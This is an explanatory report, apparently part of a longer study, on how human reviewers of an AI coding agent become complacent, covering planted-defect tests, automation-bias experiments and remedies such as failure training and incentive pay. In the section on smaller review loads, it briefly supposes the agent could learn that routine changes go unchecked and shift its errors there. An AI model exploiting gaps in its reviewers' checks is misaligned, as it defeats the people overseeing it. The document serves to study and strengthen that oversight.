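Reviewers also need to know that the researchers removed the agent's errors before the test. Otherwise they would return to their jobs believing the agent had written almost 1,000 correct changes in a row, and they might check its real work less carefully.

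#### Limits on judging individuals

Employers should not use the main result to judge individual reviewers. If all 80 reviewers in the late group had the same 60% chance of catching the defect, about 32 would still miss it. The 32 who missed it in the invented result may therefore be no worse at reviewing than the 48 who caught it.

In the planted-error group, the 26 earlier errors provide more information about each reviewer. But if reviewers differ from one another as little as the airport screeners did, a score based on those errors has a reliability of only about 0.39.

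The researchers should put these limits in the agreement with the companies before recruiting starts. Each company receives only the combined results for all 20 companies, because a figure for its own four or five late reviewers could reveal who missed the defect. After the debriefing and the deadline for withdrawing data, the researchers destroy the file that links names to results.

### A smaller version for one team

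A company with ten reviewers can run a four-week version during ordinary work. It should give all ten the defect in the fourth week. For comparison, the company can hire about 30 outside reviewers for two days each and give them the same defect on the second day, after about 25 correct changes. The outsiders don't know the company's code, though, so they may catch the defect less often than the team would have in its own first week.

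The company can't verify all of the agent's work, because ten people each reviewing 25 changes a day cover about 5,000 changes in four weeks. Someone could recheck a random 200, but even if all 200 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, each reviewer might have received about seven wrong changes before the defect. The result should therefore be described as the hit rate "after four weeks of ordinary work", not "after 475 correct changes".

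The planted defect needs stricter containment here because the team works on the live product. The release system should block any version that contains it, and someone outside the team should be ready to remove it at once. The testers can also delete the permission check from a staff-only page that shows made-up customers, so that no real record is exposed if both the block and the removal fail. The consent form, the debriefing and the ban on judging individuals stay the same. In a team of ten, colleagues can easily guess who missed the defect, so only the outside tester should see individual results.

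Suppose 24 of the 30 outsiders (80%) and five of the ten team members (50%) catch the defect. If the team's true rate were also 80%, the chance of five or fewer catching it would be only about 3%. But allowing for uncertainty in the outsiders' rate as well, the rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the team doing 64 points worse to 4 points better, so the 30-point gap might still be chance.

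The logs can be more useful than the hit rate in a team this small. If four of the five reviewers who missed the defect never opened the file, the company can act on that without knowing the exact size of the decline. If all five opened the file and read the changed lines, the company should find out whether they knew how to test a permission check.

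## Choosing and testing a remedy

In the invented eight-week result, 60% of the late group caught the deleted permission check, compared with 80% of the early group. A quarter of the late group never opened the file, and 80% of those who opened it caught the defect. If training in reading access-control code raised that 80% to 90%, the late group's hit rate would rise only to 67.5%, because a quarter of the reviewers would still not open the file. If the company instead got everyone to open the file, and the extra readers did as well as the others, the hit rate would be 80%.

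The choice of remedy therefore depends on the cause of the decline. Breaks, rotation and lighter loads make sense if reviewers are tired. If errors have become too rare, the company can plant some or send reviewers only the riskiest changes. Reviewers who trust the agent too much might benefit from seeing it fail, from a reminder to stay sceptical, or from having to form their own view first. Reviewers who have lost skill need practice. Pay might help if reviewers could still find the error but don't make the effort.

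### Letting people see the system fail in training

The best evidence for a remedy against learned trust comes from the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise the system and later excluded one of them. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, then offered a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half of the students had an aid that missed two of the ten faults, while the other half had one that reported all ten.

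In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 8 of 10 (80%) failed to notice in time, compared with 2 of 11 (18%) of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The students who had seen the aid miss faults had also been checking more. They called up about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, compared with 14 in the other group.

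When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the two groups did equally well. The warned students had apparently learned from one miss during the test what the others had learned in training. This suggests that the training works by letting students experience the aid's first failure where it does no harm.

The benefit did not extend to wrong advice. At the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, about the same number in each group. By then every student had encountered two faults that the aid missed, and those with the special training had encountered four. The students had learned not to rely on the aid to detect faults, but most still believed its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from an earlier experiment by the same research group, in which false diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses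 more thoroughly but did not make them check more while the aid was silent.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey later tested with 88 students whether seeing a false diagnosis protects people against the next one. They gave half the students a false diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a false one at the end.

| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
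|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of students without an earlier failure followed the false diagnosis, and 5% of students with one did. With only 11 errors in total, the difference is borderline on an exact test (p is about 0.05), but the effect on checking supports it. In the groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students with an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. This gap lasted for the whole two hours, even though the trust ratings of students with an early failure slowly recovered.

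Training for the code reviewers should cover every kind of failure the company cares about. A session that uses deleted lines may not help them notice a false statement in the agent's summary or a check that the agent never wrote. These experiments don't show whether the effect would last through six weeks of correct work, since the longest session lasted an afternoon.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

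A reminder is much cheaper than training, but the evidence that it works is poor. In the life-support experiment, students who received only a warning missed the first silent fault 80% of the time. Mackworth's appeals to pay attention had not helped either.

*Interacting with fallible AI* tested the idea directly. Peters and Scharlau, psychologists at Paderborn University, had 131 people classify 216 images, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. For the first 72 images, the advice had a 90% chance of being right. That chance then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images before returning to 90%.

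All participants were told that the AI was good but could make mistakes. The sceptical group was also told to be cautious, that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, and that human intuition was a useful guide to them. These extra instructions made almost no difference. In the bad phase, sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.0 to 1.4 in the sceptical group and to 1.3 in the other. Participants' answers matched the wrong advice 44% of the time in the sceptical group and 46% in the other. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice, so the extra instructions did slight harm and had no clear benefit. Of the four versions of the experiment (two tasks, each in the laboratory and online), only one showed the expected improvement.

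Instructions may still help. Participants read this instruction only at the start, and Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance. Both groups had also seen about seven errors before the advice got worse, so the neutral group already had reason to be cautious. A reminder might do more for people who have never seen the system fail. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from earlier research that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That seems too strong for training, given the experiment with 88 students, but about right for a single instruction.

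### Teaching people to judge their own performance

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were often very confident even when they had missed a defect. An obvious response is to teach people how good they are at finding defects, so that they might check more when they have reason to doubt themselves.

Liu reanalysed an experiment by He and colleagues in which 249 people solved two batches of logical-reasoning problems with AI advice, some of it wrong. Between the batches, some took a tutorial designed to correct their view of their own performance. Among those who had misjudged themselves at first, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, because people selected for a bad first estimate usually make a better second one.

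Accuracy under wrong advice did not improve. The tutorial's estimated effect was a loss of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0). This is consistent with a small benefit, but not with one large enough to close a 20-point gap. Explanations of the AI's advice made no measurable difference either.

One possible reason is that reviewers who learn that they catch fewer errors than they thought may read more carefully, or may decide that the agent is more reliable than they are. A company that tested such a tutorial only by asking reviewers to estimate their own scores would conclude that it had worked.

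### Paying for careful review

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that as an AI model improves, it becomes more expensive to get people to review its output carefully. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises their argument, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As errors become rarer, reviewers spend their effort on output that is almost always correct, and the pay needed to make that effort worthwhile rises sharply.

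A small invented calculation shows why. Suppose reading a change carefully costs the reviewer effort worth $5, and careful reading catches 85% of wrong changes while approving unread catches none. The company can't see how carefully anyone reads, so it pays a bonus for every change that turns out to be correct in the end. If a share p of the agent's changes is wrong, careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.85 × p. It is worth the effort only if

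bonus × 0.85 × p ≥ $5

| Share of changes that are wrong | Bonus needed per correct change |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $29 |
| 1 in 100 | $588 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,882 |

The bonus rises steeply because the company pays it on nearly every change, including correct ones that the reviewer could have approved unread. Suppose each error that gets through does $50,000 of damage. At one error in 1,000, careful reading prevents $42.50 of damage per change and costs $5 of effort, but the company would have to pay a bonus of almost $5,900 per change to ensure it. According to the Wharton summary, a rational company may therefore delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

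*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. For simple bonuses like this one, the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more elaborate rules, the necessary pay might grow more slowly, but it still has no upper limit as p approaches zero if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct.

#### What the argument assumes

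The proof by Yin and colleagues assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort and know how often the AI is wrong, that the employer can't observe effort, and that payments can't be negative. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If the company could fine a reviewer $5,882 for each missed error, the incentive would be the same as with a bonus, and reviewers would rarely have to pay. Employees don't usually pay such fines, but they can lose a job or a reputation, and many care about doing the work well. The argument therefore shows that a bonus for accuracy is a poor way to motivate careful review, but it doesn't show that careful review is unaffordable.

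Paying reviewers for the errors they catch avoids the problem. A reward of $5,882 for each real error caught would cost the company only $5 per change on average. But a careful reviewer would earn it about once every 18 working days, and few people would like to depend on that. Yin and colleagues propose paying for planted errors instead. If three in every 100 changes contain a planted error, a reward of $196 per catch gives the same incentive at the same average cost, and a careful reviewer would collect one or two rewards a day. This works only while reviewers can't tell planted errors from natural ones. It also makes errors more common, which by itself raises the hit rate.

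None of this shows how people respond to such pay. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data with simulated workers who follow the model's own formulas. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one stayed more alert. That result fits the incentive argument and learned trust equally well. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer that knew the true error rate almost always checked either everything or nothing, switching between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. If people had a similar threshold, they wouldn't check a very reliable agent at all, but the experiment didn't involve people.

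### Changing how the work is arranged

#### A judgement before the answer

Some systems ask people for their own judgement before showing them the model's. This does not prevent large losses from automation bias. The chess players and the dermatologists all gave their own judgement first, and they still did worse when the advice was wrong. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat.

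In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) added steps to this arrangement. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, deciding once alone and again after seeing the AI's answer. After each of 30 problems, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust. Doctors wrongly switched to 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers therefore had the system either present arguments against its own answer or impose a pause when trust was high, and both measures reduced overreliance.

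A very reliable agent would be a harder case. This AI was right only 64% to 71% of the time, so trust rose and fell, and the system interrupted only sometimes. After six weeks of correct code, trust would be constantly high. The system would then interrupt almost every change with an argument against correct code, and reviewers would probably learn to click past the interruptions.

Help may work better when reviewers ask for it. Liu cites a study by Nair and colleagues in which people were less susceptible to misleading advice if they had requested it. A company could easily try hiding the agent's summary until the reviewer clicks to see it.

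#### Forcing reviewers to open the file

Since most of the extra misses in the invented result came from unopened files, the company could block approval until the reviewer has opened every changed file. But opening a file doesn't ensure that the reviewer will notice an error in it. In an earlier experiment with the life-support system, Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 people who followed a false diagnosis had called up all the readings that contradicted it. They had spent no longer on those readings than on ordinary ones, whereas people who caught the error slowed down. A reviewer who opens a file only to unlock the approve button may behave the same way. The rule could then eliminate unopened files but hardly change the hit rate.

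#### Smaller review loads

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI is confident. The best policy in the paper's analysis lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people.

For code, the company could sort changes by what they affect. Suppose 60 of the agent's 67 daily changes are routine, with one error in 10,000, and the other seven affect permissions or payments, with about one error in 115. If the reviewer checks only those seven, errors become almost nine times as common in the reviewed work, and the reviewer has up to an hour for each change instead of seven minutes. However, about 9% of all errors then reach customers without any review. That could be an acceptable tradeoff if the sorting is right, but not if the agent's errors moved into the routine changes, whether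 by accident or because the agent had learned that nobody checks them. Reviewing a random sample of routine changes would give some protection against this.

#### Rotation and practice

Breaks made no difference to detection in an hour of simulated baggage screening, but detection hadn't fallen during that hour anyway. Rotation between tasks may help more with trust, because each reviewer sees a shorter run of correct work from the same agent. How much it helps depends on the shape of p(n). Under the logistic model fitted to the invented hit rates, the hit rate of a reviewer who leaves after two weeks (670 changes) would already have fallen to about 60%. Rotation also leaves reviewers less familiar with the code, and those who return to the agent may trust it as much as they did when they left.

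To protect reviewers' skill, the company could leave part of the job to them. In the same earlier experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared aids that did different amounts of the work. When the aid was switched off, people whose aid had also carried out the repairs were worse at keeping the system stable, while those who had done the repairs themselves had kept improving. But people followed the false diagnosis about equally often with all the aids. Having reviewers write some access-control code each month might therefore preserve their skill but not make them less trusting.

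### Which remedies have faced a long reliable stretch

| Remedy | Main target | Longest error-free run before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in training | Learned trust | 20 diagnoses in two hours |
| Instruction to stay sceptical | Learned trust | No long run; about one in ten pieces of advice was wrong even in the good phases |
| Self-assessment tutorial | Overconfidence | No long run; wrong advice mixed in |
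| Pay | Falling effort | Only models and simulations |
| Own judgement first | Learned trust | No long run; about one in five suggestions was bad before the decline |
| Pauses and counter-arguments | Learned trust | No long run; about one in three answers was wrong |
| Leaving part of the job to people | Loss of skill | A few hours at most |
| Smaller loads, rotation between agents | Rarity, trust, fatigue | Apparently untested |

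Training with failures is the only remedy that has been tested over anything like a clean run, and that test lasted two hours, much less than six weeks. The experiment, which had 88 students, also found no decline in detection for the training to correct. Among students without an earlier failure, 16 of 22 rejected the false diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 19 of 22 did after 20. The early failure seems to have made people more careful in general, which is useful, but this result doesn't show that training can stop detection from falling over a long stretch.

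### Testing a remedy fairly

The simplest fair test is to randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the remedy and give both groups the same faulty change after the same number of correct ones. If the remedy contains errors, as failure training does, those errors have to come before the run of correct changes begins. The comparison group should get a training session of the same length with the same general warning, as in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise the remedy group might do better only because someone had recently paid attention to them.

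The error must also have the same ceiling in both groups, where the ceiling is the hit rate of fresh, forewarned reviewers. If the ceiling is 85%, a remedy that raises the late hit rate from 60% to 75% has closed 15 percentage points of a 25-point gap.

To find out whether a remedy stops the decline or just makes everyone better, testers need early groups as well. These two invented outcomes call for different conclusions:

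| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Without the remedy | 80% | 60% |
| With a checklist | 90% | 70% |
| With failure training | 80% | 75% |

The checklist improves detection by ten points both early and late, so the decline stays as steep as before. The training removes most of the decline. Detecting the 15-point difference between the two late groups takes about 149 reviewers per group, but showing that the decline has shrunk by 15 points takes about 261 in each of four groups. A company that only wants reviewers to catch more errors after the model has been reliable for a long time can test just the two late groups.

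Testers should use at least two kinds of failure, one that resembles the training and one that doesn't, and give each to different reviewers. The training that Bahner and colleagues studied would have looked like a cure for overreliance if they had tested only missed alarms, and useless if they had tested only false diagnoses.

#### Measuring the cost

Testers also have to count the extra queries a remedy causes about correct changes. Suppose it raises the late hit rate by 15 points and the share of correct changes that reviewers query from 4% to 10%. If one change in 1,000 is wrong, the company has to review about 6,700 changes and handle about 400 additional queries to catch one additional error. At 15 minutes per query, that is 100 hours of work, not counting any time lost to slower reading. That much work may be justified to catch a leak of customers' records, but not a misplaced date.

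#### Repeating the test later

New procedures attract attention, and some of their benefit may disappear once they become routine. Testers have to plan for this at the start, for example by assigning half of each group to encounter the failure in week 8 and the other half in week 26. If the remedy raises the detection rate by 15 percentage points in week 8 but only three in week 26, most of its benefit lasted only a few months.

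That design takes almost 600 people, with 149 reviewers per group at each date. An easier check is to follow both groups' logs over the half-year and see whether the remedy group still opens more files and spends more time on them. If the difference is gone by week 20, the benefit probably is too. Reviewers can keep opening files long after they stop reading them, so if the difference persists, a late planted failure is still necessary.
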